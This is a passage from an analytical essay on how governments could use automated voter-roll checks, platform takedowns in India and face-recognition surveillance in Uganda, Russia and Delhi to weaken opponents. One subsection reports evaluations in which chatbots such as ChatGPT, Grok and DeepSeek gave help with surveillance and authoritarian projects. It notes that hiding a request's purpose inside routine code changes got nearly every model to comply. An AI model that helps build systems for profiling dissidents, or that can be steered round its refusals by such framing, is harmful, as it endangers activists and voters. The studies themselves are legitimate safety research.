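| Not cleared in time | 4,848 | 2,376 |
| Votes cast | 96,152 | 96,624 |

The incumbent wins by 472 votes. The 40% backlog doesn't require deliberate delay. At 20 minutes each, the 18,060 cases would take 6,020 hours, and ten officials working 40 hours a week would finish about 60% of them in nine weeks.

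The software can flag more of the challenger's supporters without data on how anyone votes. A rule that doesn't mention party will do this if those supporters move house more often or have names that officials spell in several ways. The rates in this example are invented, but India's revision of its voter rolls has produced real ones.

If 102,000 people favour the challenger and 98,000 favour the incumbent, the challenger loses 4,896 votes to the same software and the incumbent loses 2,352. The challenger still wins by 1,456. Equal error rates wouldn't change the winner in either contest. If the software flagged 9% of both groups in the closer contest, the challenger would win by 1,928.

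In general, let *C* and *I* be the numbers of people who support the challenger and the incumbent, *p* and *q* the shares of each group that the software flags, and *r* the share of flagged people whom officials don't clear in time. The challenger's margin is then

*C*(1 − *pr*) − *I*(1 − *qr*).

If *p* is larger than *q*, the incumbent overturns any lead smaller than *r*(*p* − *q*) / (2 − *r*(*p* + *q*)) of the electorate. With the numbers above, that is 1.24%, or about 2,490 votes. The lead at risk is roughly half the difference between the two sides' rates of lost votes, here 4.8% and 2.4%. Unequal errors therefore decide only close contests. But a parliamentary majority can depend on a few close districts, and one group of officials can apply the same settings in all of them.

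Most real election rules have much smaller effects than the roll check in the district above. Grimmer and Hersh (2024), in *How Election Rules Affect Who Wins*, consider a law that targets 4% of voters, 60% of whom are Democrats, and lowers their turnout by three percentage points. In a state of a million voters that Democrats would have won with 51%, Republicans gain a net 240 votes, and the Democratic share falls by about a hundredth of a point. The roll check moves the challenger's share by more than fifty times as much because it affects 9% of voters, two-thirds of them on one side, and stops 40% of those affected from voting.

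Grimmer and Hersh conclude that the rules to worry about are those that strongly affect a large, politically uniform group. Software makes it easy to check a large group, and blocking someone's registration has a stronger effect than asking them to bring a document. Whether the people blocked are politically uniform depends on the place and the data.

### Why automated enforcement might fail

The strongest objection to the second premise is that automation also makes enforcement worse in ways that hurt the incumbent. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that any threshold for flagging opponents hurts a ruler, because false positives turn innocent people into enemies and false negatives leave real opponents free. Serious dissidents are also rare, so even an accurate system would flag mostly innocent people. Screening a million people for ten dissidents with 99% accuracy would produce about 10,000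 false alarms.

Fear also makes the data less reliable. People who expect punishment hide their opinions, so engineers have little honest dissent to train a model on. Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem" in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. Local officials distort the data too, underreporting trouble when their superiors want stability and exaggerating it when they want vigilance. An earlier abstract by Yang, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), reports an experiment with data on Chinese censorship. AI was less accurate where there had been more repression, and its accuracy fell furthest in crises, when a censor needs it most.

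People who do speak out learn to use puns, homophones and euphemisms that the software doesn't yet recognize. In November 2022, Chinese protesters against covid lockdowns held up blank sheets of paper, which contained no forbidden words. The government lifted most of the restrictions within weeks, but detained some of the protesters. Anastasopoulos and Lian call such cycles of tightening and sudden loosening "threshold whiplash". The government was also under economic strain, so the protests may not have been decisive, and the party stayed in power. In Iran, street cameras failed to make women wear headscarves, and the government put down the much larger protests of January 2026 with live ammunition.

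This is persuasive about finding hidden dissidents in an autocracy, but election enforcement is mostly an easier task. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is good at identifying known people and filtering predictable content. An opposition party's candidates, accounts and strongholds are public, and its supporters may be half the electorate. In the hypothetical district, the incumbent wins the seat through the same errors that would waste a secret policeman's time. If the software flags opponents twice as often as supporters, the incumbent doesn't need it to be more accurate. An incumbent in a democracy probably also starts with better data than an autocrat, because people there still say what they think.

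Backlash is a bigger obstacle, because an election gives angry people an easy way to act. In the hypothetical district, the incumbent ends up with 96,624 votes and a lead of 472. If 237 of those voters, about one in 400, switched sides in disgust, the challenger would win. But they would have to learn before polling day what had happened, and care about it.

### What newer language models change

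The number of false alarms depends on the error rate, which a second check can lower. Anastasopoulos and Lian therefore go too far when they maintain that better AI can't solve these problems and that "no amount of processing power" can change the arithmetic of rare events. Having a language model re-examine the 10,000 false alarms would cost $10,000 to $40,000 at the price that Lermen and colleagues paid per profile. If that check cleared 99% of them, 100 would remain.

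Something similar worked in another of their tests, which matched Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn profiles. When a model reasoned about the most likely candidates instead of taking the most similar one, the share of accounts it matched correctly rose from 4.4% to 45.1%, with 99% of its answers correct in both cases. But predicting whether somebody will organise a protest next month is much harder than identifying an account's owner, whom a model can look up, and a second check may repeat the first one's mistake.

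Newer models also reduce the data problem, though it isn't clear by how much. They learn from text from around the world, much of it written by people with no reason to fear a censor. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) warned that someone could build a classifier for political dissent from only a few examples. Yang's earlier abstract reports that the existence of the free world can improve a censor's AI. Law is more sceptical, noting that political slang on Weibo differs from the language on Western platforms and citing simulations in which foreign data didn't make up for the bias in domestic data. New slang remains a problem for any model.

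Models can also help build the systems. For *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant*, Hussain (2026) sent 110 surveillance-related requests to the free public version of ChatGPT between March and May 2026 and read every answer. The requests covered seven areas, including camera networks, profiling individuals and censorship. ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of the 55 plain requests. It helped with six of the seven plain requests about infrastructure, but only four of the 11 about disinformation and censorship.

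Hussain's study didn't aim for a representative sample of requests, so the 60% success rate may not hold for what officials would ask. The study tested one system, and one person scored the answers. It didn't test whether the designs would work. Much of the advice is probably available in manuals and forums, so a skilled engineer would gain little from it, but a ministry with few engineers might gain a lot. The results bear on how hard surveillance systems are to build, but they don't show that such systems could understand coded speech or avoid a backlash.

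Hall, in *The Dictatorship Eval*, got a different result from ChatGPT in March 2026. ChatGPT and Claude resisted every direct request for help with authoritarian projects, while Grok complied with half and DeepSeek with nearly 80%. The results probably differ because Hall's direct requests made their purpose obvious, whereas many of Hussain's read like ordinary engineering questions. When Hall asked for routine changes to software whose purpose was clear only from the surrounding code, all five models in the test complied almost every time. Later models may behave differently, but an official can ask for help with a voter database without mentioning the election.

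The company that runs a model can still cut off users. In February 2025, OpenAI banned accounts it linked to China that had used ChatGPT to debug a tool for finding human rights protests on social media. It could do this because the accounts were on its own service. A government that runs an openly available model on its own computers can keep its requests private, and no company can cut off its access.

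## Automated removal of political speech in India

India's government can have posts removed by the million without its own AI. Officials write the orders, and companies such as Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, run the software that applies them to every copy of a post. This arrangement is only a few years old, and most of the growth in removals came in 2026.

### How an order reaches a platform

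The older route is Section 69A of the Information Technology Act of 2000. Vengattil and Kalra explain that for years only the IT ministry, the broadcasting ministry and the courts could order removals, and only on narrow grounds such as national security and public order. Officials had to give written reasons and let the affected speaker respond. According to Sinha, the Supreme Court upheld the section in 2015 expressly because of these limits.

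In 2023 the government opened a second route that avoids them. Under Rule 3(1)(d) of the country's IT Rules, federal and state agencies, including the police, can send a platform a notice about content that breaks any law. A platform that leaves the content up can lose safe harbour under Section 79(3)(b) of the Act. Singh (2026), in *‘Bid to eliminate the messenger’*, describes officials using this section against journalists, activists and political parties, who have little legal recourse. In 2024 the government added Sahyog, a website for sending these notices to platforms. X calls it a "censorship portal" and has challenged it in court.

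The IT ministry changed the rules again on 10 February 2026, effective 20 February. Platforms now have three hours to comply with a notice instead of 36. Rule 4(4) had asked large platforms to "endeavour" to use automated tools. It now requires them to use such tools to find and block anything "exactly identical" to content they have already removed under Rule 3(1)(d), and they risk losing safe harbour if they don't. The new rule also gives users some protection by requiring "appropriate human oversight" and periodic reviews of the tools for accuracy and bias.

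A platform has three hours to act on a notice, which leaves no realistic chance to hear from the user or go to court. Akash Karmakar, a technology lawyer quoted by Digital Rights Monitor (2026), said the deadline assumes "no application of mind or real world ability to resist compliance". *Meta Streamlines State Censorship in India with Automated Takedowns* (Iyer, 2026) cites reports that Meta has connected its systems directly to Sahyog and processes the orders without employee review.

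The government disputes this. News On AIR's *Govt debunks article claiming content blocks surged during Delhi protests* (2026) reports that an official fact-checking unit called an article with a similar claim misleading. The dispute is about how Meta handles the original orders, not whether its software then looks for copies, which Meta itself confirms.

### How one order becomes thousands of removals

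Suppose a police officer enters a video's link into Sahyog. Meta blocks the video in India, and its copy-matching software then blocks all matching posts, both existing and new. If 4,000 people have shared copies of the video, the officer's link leads to 4,001 restrictions, including 4,000 on posts that no official has looked at.

This is probably the main reason the government's figures and Meta's are so far apart. Of the roughly 298,000 links the government counted between March and July 2026, 82%, or more than 244,000, came from state governments, according to Business Today (2026). The rest came from other authorities, including the cybercrime unit. Meta alone restricted 5.44 million items in India in the first half of 2026, up from 41,357 in the previous six months and 1,090 in the second half of 2022, according to Zahra (2026) in *Meta’s content restrictions in India surge 131-Fold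 to 54.4 Lakh*.

The two counts cover different months, and Meta received only some of the links. Even if Meta had received all of them, it would have restricted about 18 items per link. The number per link probably varies a lot, because most posts have few copies and a few have a great many. Five thousand popular clips with a thousand copies each would account for most of Meta's total.

Meta attributes the jump to automated detection of "100% identical copies" rather than to more legal requests. This probably explains most of the increase, but requests seem to have grown too. Iyer cites nearly 200,000 removal orders between March and July 2026, compared with about 2,300 in the year from October 2024. Vengattil and Kalra report that Google received requests covering more than 65,000 items in the first half of 2026, its highest figure ever for India.

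Courts also seem to have become less important. According to Meta's country page for India, court orders about AI-generated content showing local politicians led to more than 22,000 restrictions in the second half of 2025, over half of the total. Directions from two ministries and the cybercrime unit led to about 9,000. If courts ordered removals at a similar rate in 2026, court orders account for a tiny share of the 5.44 million.

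A large total alone isn't evidence of political censorship. In Indonesia, where Meta also has to restrict content automatically, the company blocked 20.6 million items in the same six months, almost four times as many as in India. More than 20 million of those concerned alleged illegal gambling. Indonesia's numbers have been falling. Together the two countries made up about 96% of the items Meta restricted under local laws worldwide.

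India's removals cover a wider range of subjects than Indonesia's. Zahra lists online gaming, AI-generated depictions of public figures, threats to India's sovereignty, gender-based harassment and content promoting hostility between communities, but gives no figure for each. Gaming may dominate in India too, but even if it made up 97% of the total, as gambling did in Indonesia, the remaining 3% would be about 160,000 items, nearly four times everything Meta restricted in India in the previous half-year.

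### The posts showing Rahul Gandhi

The Indian Youth Congress, the youth wing of the main opposition party, thinks the software removes far more than copies. Its social media head, Manu Jain, petitioned the Delhi High Court on 25 November 2026 to strike down the new Rule 4(4). *Youth Congress moves Delhi High Court alleging Meta using Rahul Gandhi's name* (Jha, 2026) describes the evidence, several notices party members received between 29 September and 23 November saying their posts were "unavailable in India". The posts included a wedding invitation to Gandhi, birthday wishes between party workers, photographs of workers with Gandhi and material about his lecture at the University of Chicago.

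According to the petition, the only thing these posts have in common is Gandhi's name or photograph, and Meta seems to be using both as keywords. Each notice said an automated system had restricted the post under the IT Rules, but none identified an order. Meta blocked some posts months after publication, and it blocked and restored the Chicago post on the same day.

These posts are hard to reconcile with the text of the rule. Software that finds only "exactly identical" copies can flag a wedding photograph only if somebody has already ordered that photograph removed, which is possible but would be strange. More likely, the software matches more loosely than Meta's phrase "100% identical copies" suggests. Meta has a practical reason to match loosely, because exact hashing is easy to evade. Sinha reports that Meta described the rollout as an "unprecedented" technical effort that it was still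 refining.

The evidence that something went wrong is stronger than the evidence for the keyword theory. A filter that blocked every mention of the opposition leader would have removed an enormous number of posts, but the petition relies on several notices. Other causes could produce the same pattern. For example, if police ordered the removal of a deepfake that opened with a genuine press photograph of Gandhi, a tool that compares single frames could flag every other post with that photograph. That wouldn't explain the blocking of posts that have only Gandhi's name in common. Jain also chose which posts to show the court, so they can't be used to estimate how often Meta blocks posts about Gandhi, or whether it blocks posts about Narendra Modi less often.

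Others have similar complaints. Meta restricted two Instagram videos in which LiveLaw, a legal news site, reported on Supreme Court proceedings. The site filed its own petition, and on 19 November the Delhi High Court issued notice, asking the other side to respond (LiveLaw 2026, reporting on its own case). Sinha also mentions the cartoonist Satish Acharya, whose Instagram account Meta restricted from September to October, and people whose posts discussed a memoir by Sonia Gandhi, a former president of the Congress party. RSF's *Video report on land earmarked for a data centre disappears from Instagram* (2026) describes the loss of a piece of environmental journalism.

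Few of these people are politicians, and court reporting isn't an obvious target for a party that wants to win elections. This makes it more plausible that faulty or indiscriminate software caused some of the removals. On the other hand, several of the complaints concern critics of the government or material about its opponents. Meta may block just as many posts by BJP supporters, though, since they have less reason to sue a government they voted for.

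### Removals around the October protests

Political motives are easier to suspect in the removal of posts about the protests against Gyanesh Kumar, the chief election commissioner. On 10 October 2026 the Cockroach Janta Party, a satirical youth movement that began on Instagram, led a demonstration in Delhi to demand Kumar's resignation over the revision of voter rolls. Opposition parties joined the call, according to *Silencing Digital Dissent* (2026) by the digital rights group SFLC.in. By the middle of the month, the group had documented the removal of more than 200 posts about the protests.

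On the day of the march, the IT ministry sent Meta an advisory. Iyer reports that it asked the company to make sure its recommendation algorithms didn't cause "disproportionate exposure of users to a single or limited set of narratives". The ministry also asked for context on images of ongoing public events. A day later, Instagram restricted a video that already had over 11 million views, which showed a woman clinging to a pole while police tried to detain her.

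Police sources gave a different account, saying that around 300 posts had come down because they spread rumours or could cause unrest (Waje, 2026, *Delhi Police gets 300 social media posts taken down*). A few days earlier, police had arrested a man on suspicion of using AI to fabricate a video of an officer sexually harassing a journalist at a protest. A fake like that could start a riot, and a neutral official might well order its removal. But women journalists had also accused the police of sexual harassment, and investigators were handling those allegations separately. The Delhi Police answer to the home ministry, so the side that decided what counted as a rumour included both officers accused of misconduct and a ministry under criticism.

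Nobody has published the 300 posts alongside SFLC.in's 200, so outsiders can't tell how many were fake. Judging by the reports, the video of the woman at the pole doesn't fit the police's explanation well, since no report describes it as fabricated.

The removals don't seem to have stopped the movement. In July, Instagram made the party's account temporarily unavailable in India after another protest, citing a "legal request". A few days later, India's education minister resigned, as the protesters had wanted. By early November the account had 24.8 million followers, more than any political party in India, though it might have grown faster without the restrictions.

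### What Meta, the government and the BJP say

Meta says it is neutral and follows Indian law. At a meeting on 24 November, its representatives told the Congress party that the company applies the same policies to every party, according to The News Minute's *Meta meets Congress leaders after protests over bias in content moderation* (2026). They said several of the disputed removals involved AI-generated or AI-altered material. Congress's social media chief, Supriya Shrinate, replied that similar AI content attacking Congress stayed up when BJP supporters posted it. Meta had blocked the accounts of two Youth Congress leaders before the meeting and later restored both.

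Meta's lawyer, Arvind Datar, also argued in court on 3 December that the Youth Congress hadn't used the complaints procedure in the IT Rules before suing, and that its quarrel with the rule was a matter between it and the government (Biswas, 2026, *Meta opposes IYC plea in Delhi HC*). The second argument is reasonable about the validity of the rule, which Meta didn't write, but less convincing about the wedding invitation. The rule requires the removal of identical copies, so if Meta's software blocks anything else, Meta is responsible for that. The court postponed the case to January because the petitioner's lawyer was unavailable, and by 4 December it had not ruled on this petition or LiveLaw's.

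The complaints procedure may be hard to use. In cases that Alt News examined, Meta sent notices that didn't identify who had ordered the restriction and gave no way to appeal. Users can still complain under the IT Rules if the app has no appeal button, but they wouldn't know what to contest.

The government says it shortened the deadline to act faster against unlawful content, and that most removals in the past two years concerned financial fraud and child sexual abuse material. Its figures also partly support its defence, since most links come from the states and rival parties run some of those, such as Kerala, where Congress leads the government. However, the 82% figure combines states run by the BJP with states run by its opponents, so it doesn't show how many orders came from each group.

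The BJP has called the protests at Meta's offices vandalism and hasn't commented on the lawsuit. One of its leaders, Sudhanshu Mittal, rejected the broader accusation, saying, "If they say the government is pressurising, they should say how," according to Dominican Republic Post's *Why is India's main opposition party protesting against Meta?* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera report. His request for evidence is fair, and the Youth Congress hasn't produced an order from a minister. But the government and Meta hold the orders and haven't shown them to the people affected.

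### Partisan orders, faulty matching and over-compliance

The complaints fit three explanations, and more than one could be true. Officials may be ordering removals to protect the governing party. Meta's software may be matching posts that it shouldn't. Or Meta may be removing more than the law requires because that is safer for the company.

There is good evidence that officials order the removal of ordinary political speech. Surya (2026), in *Delimitation bill posts to book cover*, reports that SFLC.in counted 24 blocking orders connected to a single bill on redrawing constituencies. One was an IT ministry request against a satirical X post by the film critic Prashanth Rangaswamy. In another case, the Delhi Police sent notices about two AI-generated videos by the Congress party that showed Modi with the businessman Gautam Adani. Meta restricted both videos, although it said they broke none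 of its rules, according to Digital Watch's *Meta restricts Congress AI videos in India*.

Software didn't pick the original targets in either example. It also isn't clear that the orders were partisan. Rangaswamy's post mocked the DMK, a party from Tamil Nadu, for contradicting itself over the bill, and officials may also have removed AI videos that attacked Congress. Showing partisanship would require evidence that officials treat similar posts differently depending on whom the posts hurt.

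Faulty matching is the best explanation for the removal of the birthday wishes and the wedding invitation. No party gains anything by hiding them, and a government that wanted to censor Gandhi would be unlikely to start with them. The same-day restoration of the Chicago post also suggests that someone corrected an error, though an official could have withdrawn an order.

Over-compliance probably makes the other two problems worse. Meta could lose its immunity in its largest market by users if it leaves up a post it should have blocked, but it usually faces only one annoyed user if it blocks a lawful post. A company in that position will set a loose threshold for matches and obey doubtful notices.

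The risks to Meta also depend on whose post it removes. After it briefly removed Modi's video in August, the company faced pressure from the IT ministry as well as the parliamentary committee's threat to its safe harbour. The New Indian Express' *Centre turns up heat on Meta* (2026) reports that the ministry questioned a visiting team from Meta about Instagram's recommendations, and that the minister asked whether the company took payments to promote certain content. Congress has responded to mistaken removals with a lawsuit and protests, but it can't take away safe harbour. Meta therefore has more reason to prevent errors against the prime minister than against the opposition. This could tilt removals in the BJP's favour even if every order were neutral and nobody at Meta preferred either party.

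### What would settle it

The most useful evidence would be the source order for each removed post, which is the notice that put the original item on Meta's list. Suppose researchers found that Meta had blocked 900 of 100,000 posts by Congress politicians and 300 of 100,000 by BJP politicians. The threefold gap would prove little by itself, because Congress might have posted more AI-generated videos, as Meta's explanation implies.

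The researchers would then trace the 900 posts back to their source orders. If 800 were true copies of items that police had ordered Meta to remove, the software would be working as intended under the rule, and the researchers would need to check whether police had sent similar notices about BJP posts. If 800 resembled nothing in any order, the matching would be at fault. To detect over-compliance, the researchers would need Meta's internal records of how often it questions or refuses a notice, what threshold it uses, and whether it loosened that threshold after the February amendments or the August threats.

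Shrinate's accusation would be easier to test. Researchers could collect AI-generated videos that mock Gandhi and videos that mock Modi, pair them by topic and audience, and record which ones became unavailable in India. This would show whether videos mocking one politician became unavailable more often than videos mocking the other, but not who was responsible.

Most of this information is secret. In most countries, Meta tells users which authority asked for a restriction. Its *Content Restrictions Based on Local Law* lists India among seven places where it doesn't, mainly because of "legal obligations and regulatory considerations". Rangaswamy knew about the IT ministry's request because X sent a notification. Surya describes an unanswered request under India's freedom of information law for details of the notices sent through Sahyog. Only one of the Delhi police stations that received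 similar questions replied.

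## Identifying and tracking opponents

When a platform removes a post, its author can write another. Cameras, phone records and face recognition let officials act against the author.

An incumbent can use these tools to identify opponents, track them and predict who will act next. Police who identify people from a video of a rally can arrest the organisers weeks later, which gives everyone else who attended a reason to stay away next time. By tracking a campaign manager's movements and contacts, they might discover a secret donor or an official who is about to defect. If the tools correctly predict who will organise the next rally, the incumbent can prevent it.

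### Finding people after a protest

In 2019 Uganda's police were installing a $126 million camera network in Kampala, supplied by the Chinese company Huawei. They said it would cut violent crime, but opposition leaders feared that officers would use the footage against demonstrators, according to the South China Morning Post's *Uganda spends US$126 million on surveillance system with facial recognition from Huawei*. The police confirmed that the system included face recognition in a statement quoted in The Irish Times' *Chinese surveillance systems appear across Ugandan capital Kampala*. They answered to the government of Yoweri Museveni, who had ruled for over three decades and wanted another term.

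On 18 November 2020, two months before the election, security forces arrested Museveni's main rival, the singer Robert Kyagulanyi, known as Bobi Wine, as he prepared to hold a rally. Security forces killed 54 people in the protests that followed, according to Human Rights Watch (2021). The next day the police promised to use camera footage to find everyone involved in what they called riots (*Government to use CCTV Cameras to Identify and Arrest City Rioters*, Kampala Post, 2020). They later confirmed that the Huawei cameras had helped them find some of the more than 836 suspects they had arrested, according to a report in the AI Incident Database.

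Biometric Update's *Ugandan police accused of using facial recognition system to fuel rights abuses* gives a stronger version, in which the cameras helped find all 836. Even in the weaker version, police admit using the network against people protesting a candidate's arrest. But they don't say how many suspects the software recognised, how many an officer spotted by watching the footage, or how many had been violent. Any effect of the surveillance on the vote would also be hard to separate from the effect of killing 54 people.

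The Russian evidence is more detailed because some of it comes from court files. In 2019 Nikolai Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cutout of a political prisoner. OVD-Info, a Russian group that gives protesters legal help, reports in *The stalker state* (2023) that anti-extremism police found a video of this on Telegram. The police then identified him, traced his movements through surveillance footage and detained him on a later metro trip. His offence was holding a one-man picket without permission.

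Russia never explicitly admitted using face recognition on Glukhin. The European Court of Human Rights inferred from the circumstances that it had, and ruled in July 2023 that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression.

Police used similar methods on a larger scale in 2021. OVD-Info counted at least 454 detentions made after protests had ended (Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, 2022). Of these, 363 followed a rally on 21 April for the imprisoned opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The other 91 followed several protests, including two on Moscow's Pushkin Square in the week after that year's parliamentary election. OVD-Info attributes the rise in such detentions to face recognition and social media monitoring. This is plausible, but an officer with a photograph and a list of known activists could have made some of the same identifications.

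### Stopping people before they act

In 2022 the Moscow police began detaining people before they had done anything. By August 2023 OVD-Info knew of 595 uses of face recognition against dissenters and classed 141 as "preventive". Police made these stops on public holidays and other sensitive dates, whether or not anybody had planned a protest. On Russia Day, 12 June 2022, police detained at least 67 people nationwide, 43 of them in the Moscow metro with the help of face recognition, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *OVD-Info* (2022). Officers told some of them they were on a "Russia Day bulletin", and later released several without further consequences.

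Court records published by OVD-Info show how the stops work. Sfera, the metro's face recognition system, compares passengers with a list of wanted people. Police put one man on the list on 21 September 2022. Nine days later, at 19:44, a Sfera operator told an officer that someone resembling the man was walking through a station hall. Officers detained him on the platform at 19:46. The Reuters interviews reported in Biometric Update's *Russia allegedly using facial recognition to preventatively detain protesters* fit this account. Of 29 people stopped by police in the metro, 28 said officers told them biometrics had identified them. The interviewees weren't a random sample, but they had no obvious way to coordinate their stories with police testimony.

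Very little of this is prediction in the technical sense. The software recognised faces, and the only forecast was that people who had protested before might do so again. A forecast that crude is usually wrong, but it may be good enough for the police. Suppose they list 1,000 people with past fines for protesting, of whom 50 plan to attend a rally. If they hold everyone on the list for an afternoon, they stop all 50 and also detain 950 people who had no plans to attend. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect false positives to cause resentment, but this matters less when the detention lasts a few hours and the government is not worried about losing those people's votes.

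In 2019 The Wall Street Journal alleged that Huawei technicians had helped Ugandan intelligence officers break into the encrypted messages of Bobi Wine, an opposition politician. According to BusinessLIVE's summary of the story, *Ugandan police say CCTV system will cut crime, but citizens are sceptical* (2019), police then raided a concert where opposition politicians were going to make surprise speeches, and arrested Wine and dozens of supporters. The allegation rests on one newspaper's investigation. If it is true, spying on a phone revealed the opposition's plans to the government, which a camera network could not have done.

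### The elections of 2026

Both governments had more surveillance equipment at their next elections, but most of the documented pressure took other forms. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026; Uganda* (2026) reports that state surveillance there continued to "expand significantly" during 2025. DW reported that the authorities shut off the internet before the vote on 15 January 2026. Amnesty International's *Uganda* (2026) estimates that the army and police unlawfully killed at least 16 people in the four days starting with the vote, and accuses them of arbitrarily arresting hundreds. It is unclear whether the Kampala cameras helped the army and police find anyone.

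The day after the vote, Wine posted that he had escaped from his home after soldiers raided it and switched off the electricity and his security cameras, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). If his account is right, the soldiers probably didn't want to be recorded.

Ugandans who worked with election data risked arrest. Police arrested Sarah Bireete, a lawyer who monitors elections, 16 days before the vote on charges related to accessing the voters' register, according to FIDH's *Uganda* (2026). A citizens' group built a polling-station locator more detailed than the electoral commission's, but the government shut it down and the developers were arrested, according to the Mail & Guardian commentary *Elections and power in the digital age* (2026). When a government can search its citizens' data and punishes citizens who examine election data, its misuse of either kind of data is harder to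 detect.

In Russia, the facial recognition system Sfera had spread to 60 regions by August 2026. Moscow's mayor, Sergei Sobyanin, said it had led to the detention of more than 30,000 wanted criminals in a year, according to Vesti.ru's *Собянин сообщил о 30 тысячах задержанных благодаря системе распознавания лиц*. Sobyanin was then heading the ruling United Russia party's candidate list for September's parliamentary election, and the state broadcaster tagged the article as campaign material. He had a good deal of control over the capital's cameras and was presenting them to voters as an achievement.

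Most of those 30,000 people may well have been ordinary criminal suspects, but the system catches whoever is on its lists. Radio Azattyk's *В МВД России отчитались о задержании в московском метро 140 мигрантов* reports that police used "the newest technology" to detain about 140 foreigners in the Moscow metro over alleged immigration offences. A rights group quoted in The Moscow Times' *Moscow Using Facial Recognition to Detain Men Challenging Military Conscription* (2025) says police have also used face recognition to catch men who were contesting their draft orders in court. Officials can target a new group by adding a list of names, without installing new cameras.

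United Russia won 349 of the 450 seats. Its path was easier because the Supreme Court had struck Yabloko, the only registered anti-war party, off the ballot in August, according to CIVICUS Monitor's *Anti-war party excluded from parliamentary elections* (2026). In *Repression Around Russia's Duma Election*, Shedov, Beilinson and Hart (2026) counted 590 reports of administrative pressure and 18 detentions, compared with 135 during the 2024 presidential vote. It isn't clear whether face recognition led to any of the 18 detentions.

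The number of detentions could be low for reasons other than greater police tolerance. The most popular critics were already in prison, in exile or off the ballot, so people had less to protest for. Fewer people were counting, too. Golos, the main independent election monitor, closed in 2025, and in June 2026 the authorities put OVD-Info itself on their list of "extremists", as Human Rights Watch's *Russia* (2026) reports. A count of detentions would also miss some kinds of pressure. In advice translated in The Russian Reader's *New Charges Against Russian Resistance Hero Ruslan Siddiqi* (2026), OVD-Info warned before the vote that security forces were visiting activists at home.

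In the most detailed account of tracking at this election, officials in the city of Khabarovsk allegedly told school employees to vote for particular candidates and send the principal a photograph of the completed ballot. Schools entered their staff's phone numbers into a database called "We Are Together" without asking them. After voting, each employee had to call a number, and the system recorded who had called. Officials gave principals these instructions orally so that the instructions could be described as "recommendations" if anyone complained. The account comes from a teachers' union coordinator, quoted by a legal aid project and then in Meduza's *Russian officials entered public-sector employees’ data into an electronic database* (2026). Officials in the Tula region reportedly did something similar with a "quiz" that staff could enter only by scanning a code at the polling station.

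None of this requires AI. A competent clerk could build the Khabarovsk database in a day, and the threat behind it comes from the employer. Like the letter that silenced the Jharkhand Congress account, the Khabarovsk case supports the first premise, about stake and control, but hardly supports the second, about automation.

### Cameras in Delhi and on American roads

The Delhi Police had much more advanced equipment at the student-led protests of June and July 2026. *In Modi’s India, somebody is always watching* (Inzamam and Kar, 2026) describes AI-enabled street cameras, a surveillance tower, drones, photographers working for the police and at least one officer in camera glasses. A van called Ikshana used eight cameras to match faces against police databases in real time.

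How the police used the matches is much less clear. William Tharien, a 19-year-old student, told Inzamam and Kar that he saw officers at a metro station detaining students whom they recognised from footage by their bags or masks. This is one person's account, and officers could have recognised a bag without any software. Indians have few ways to find out, because India has no dedicated law on face recognition, as Kava and Karunakaran point out in their report on a Delhi High Court petition about the surveillance. The protesters wanted the education minister to resign over a leaked exam, so the police were working for a government with a stake in the outcome, although no national election was under way.

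In the United States, many buyers control the cameras. Flock Safety has contracts in about 6,000 communities for cameras that photograph passing cars and record their number plates. Police forces can search this data and share it with each other. Journalists have documented officers using it to stalk people they knew, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Surveillance cameras becomes flashpoint in US elections*. A similar search could list every car parked outside a candidate's office, but that political use is hypothetical for now.

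Licence plate cameras became an issue in the 2026 midterm campaigns. Both candidates for governor of Pennsylvania supported a ban, and both candidates in Wisconsin promised limits. Florida's Republican administration ordered the cameras removed from land beside state highways. Rhode Island's Democratic governor paused new installations weeks before a primary, and his opponent questioned the timing. In *‘Constant surveillance is pushing us toward an authoritarian state’*, Primera (2026) traces some of the pressure for restrictions to residents such as a Florida businessman who found two of the cameras in his neighbourhood.

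Incumbents in these states gave up some surveillance because they thought voters wanted them to. This restraint depends on voters being able to see the cameras and challengers being free to complain about them. Russian voters had no Yabloko candidate to vote for and could not see who was on Sfera's lists.

### Whether fear changes votes

A chilling effect occurs when people refrain from lawful speech or action because they fear being watched or punished. Privacy International's *Global Report on the Authoritarian use of Technology* (2026), the web summary of the survey mentioned earlier, lists this effect among its key findings but does not measure it. In *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights held only that identifying and arresting peaceful protesters this way is "capable of having a chilling effect". After Moscow police visited the homes of dozens of participants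 in the 2021 Navalny rally, Amnesty International said the fear might be new because protesters used to be safe once they got home from a rally, whereas now the police could come for them at any time.

It is believable that surveillance deters people, but these arguments and testimony don't show how many stayed away from a rally, let alone from a polling station. The cases are also inconclusive. Russia had few protests around the 2026 vote, but prison sentences and the war would explain that even without cameras. In Delhi, Tharien said he "always felt watched" but kept going to the protests, and the movement grew and the minister resigned. Conspicuous surveillance may have put off other students who never spoke to a journalist, or made some of them angrier.

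A good test would measure what people do. For example, researchers could randomly choose half of a party's volunteers, tell them accurately about police use of face recognition in their city, and count how many from each half turn up to canvass. A survey asking whether people felt nervous would be much less informative, since Tharien would have said yes.

In the hypothetical district from earlier, the challenger has 101,000 supporters and the incumbent has 99,000. Suppose the challenger has 500 volunteers who each talk to 100 voters, and every 50 conversations produce one extra vote. The volunteers then add 1,000 votes, which the 101,000 already includes. If fear keeps 30% of the volunteers at home, the challenger loses 300 votes and still wins. Arresting three organisers who each direct 50 volunteers would have the same effect. To change the result through fear alone, the incumbent would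 have to keep about 2% of the challenger's supporters from voting, without losing any of its own votes.

Two per cent isn't many, but a secret ballot gives people little reason to fear voting. The Khabarovsk scheme was dangerous because it undermined that secrecy. Chilling effects normally discourage people from voting, but this scheme was meant to frighten employees into voting. Researchers who looked only for lower turnout would miss it, and might even take its effect as a good sign.

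### The public-safety case and the rules it needs

Supporters of these tools have a serious argument that they help fight crime. Flock says its cameras have helped solve about one million crimes and reunite roughly 10,000 missing people with their families. Sobyanin credits technology, along with the police, for a steep fall in car thefts and burglaries in Moscow. Both have an interest in making these claims, but searchable cameras probably do help catch car thieves. Mitchell Davis, an Illinois police chief who leads a national association of Black law enforcement executives, told reporters that towns abandoning plate readers were making "a huge mistake" and should adopt guidelines and penalties for misuse instead.

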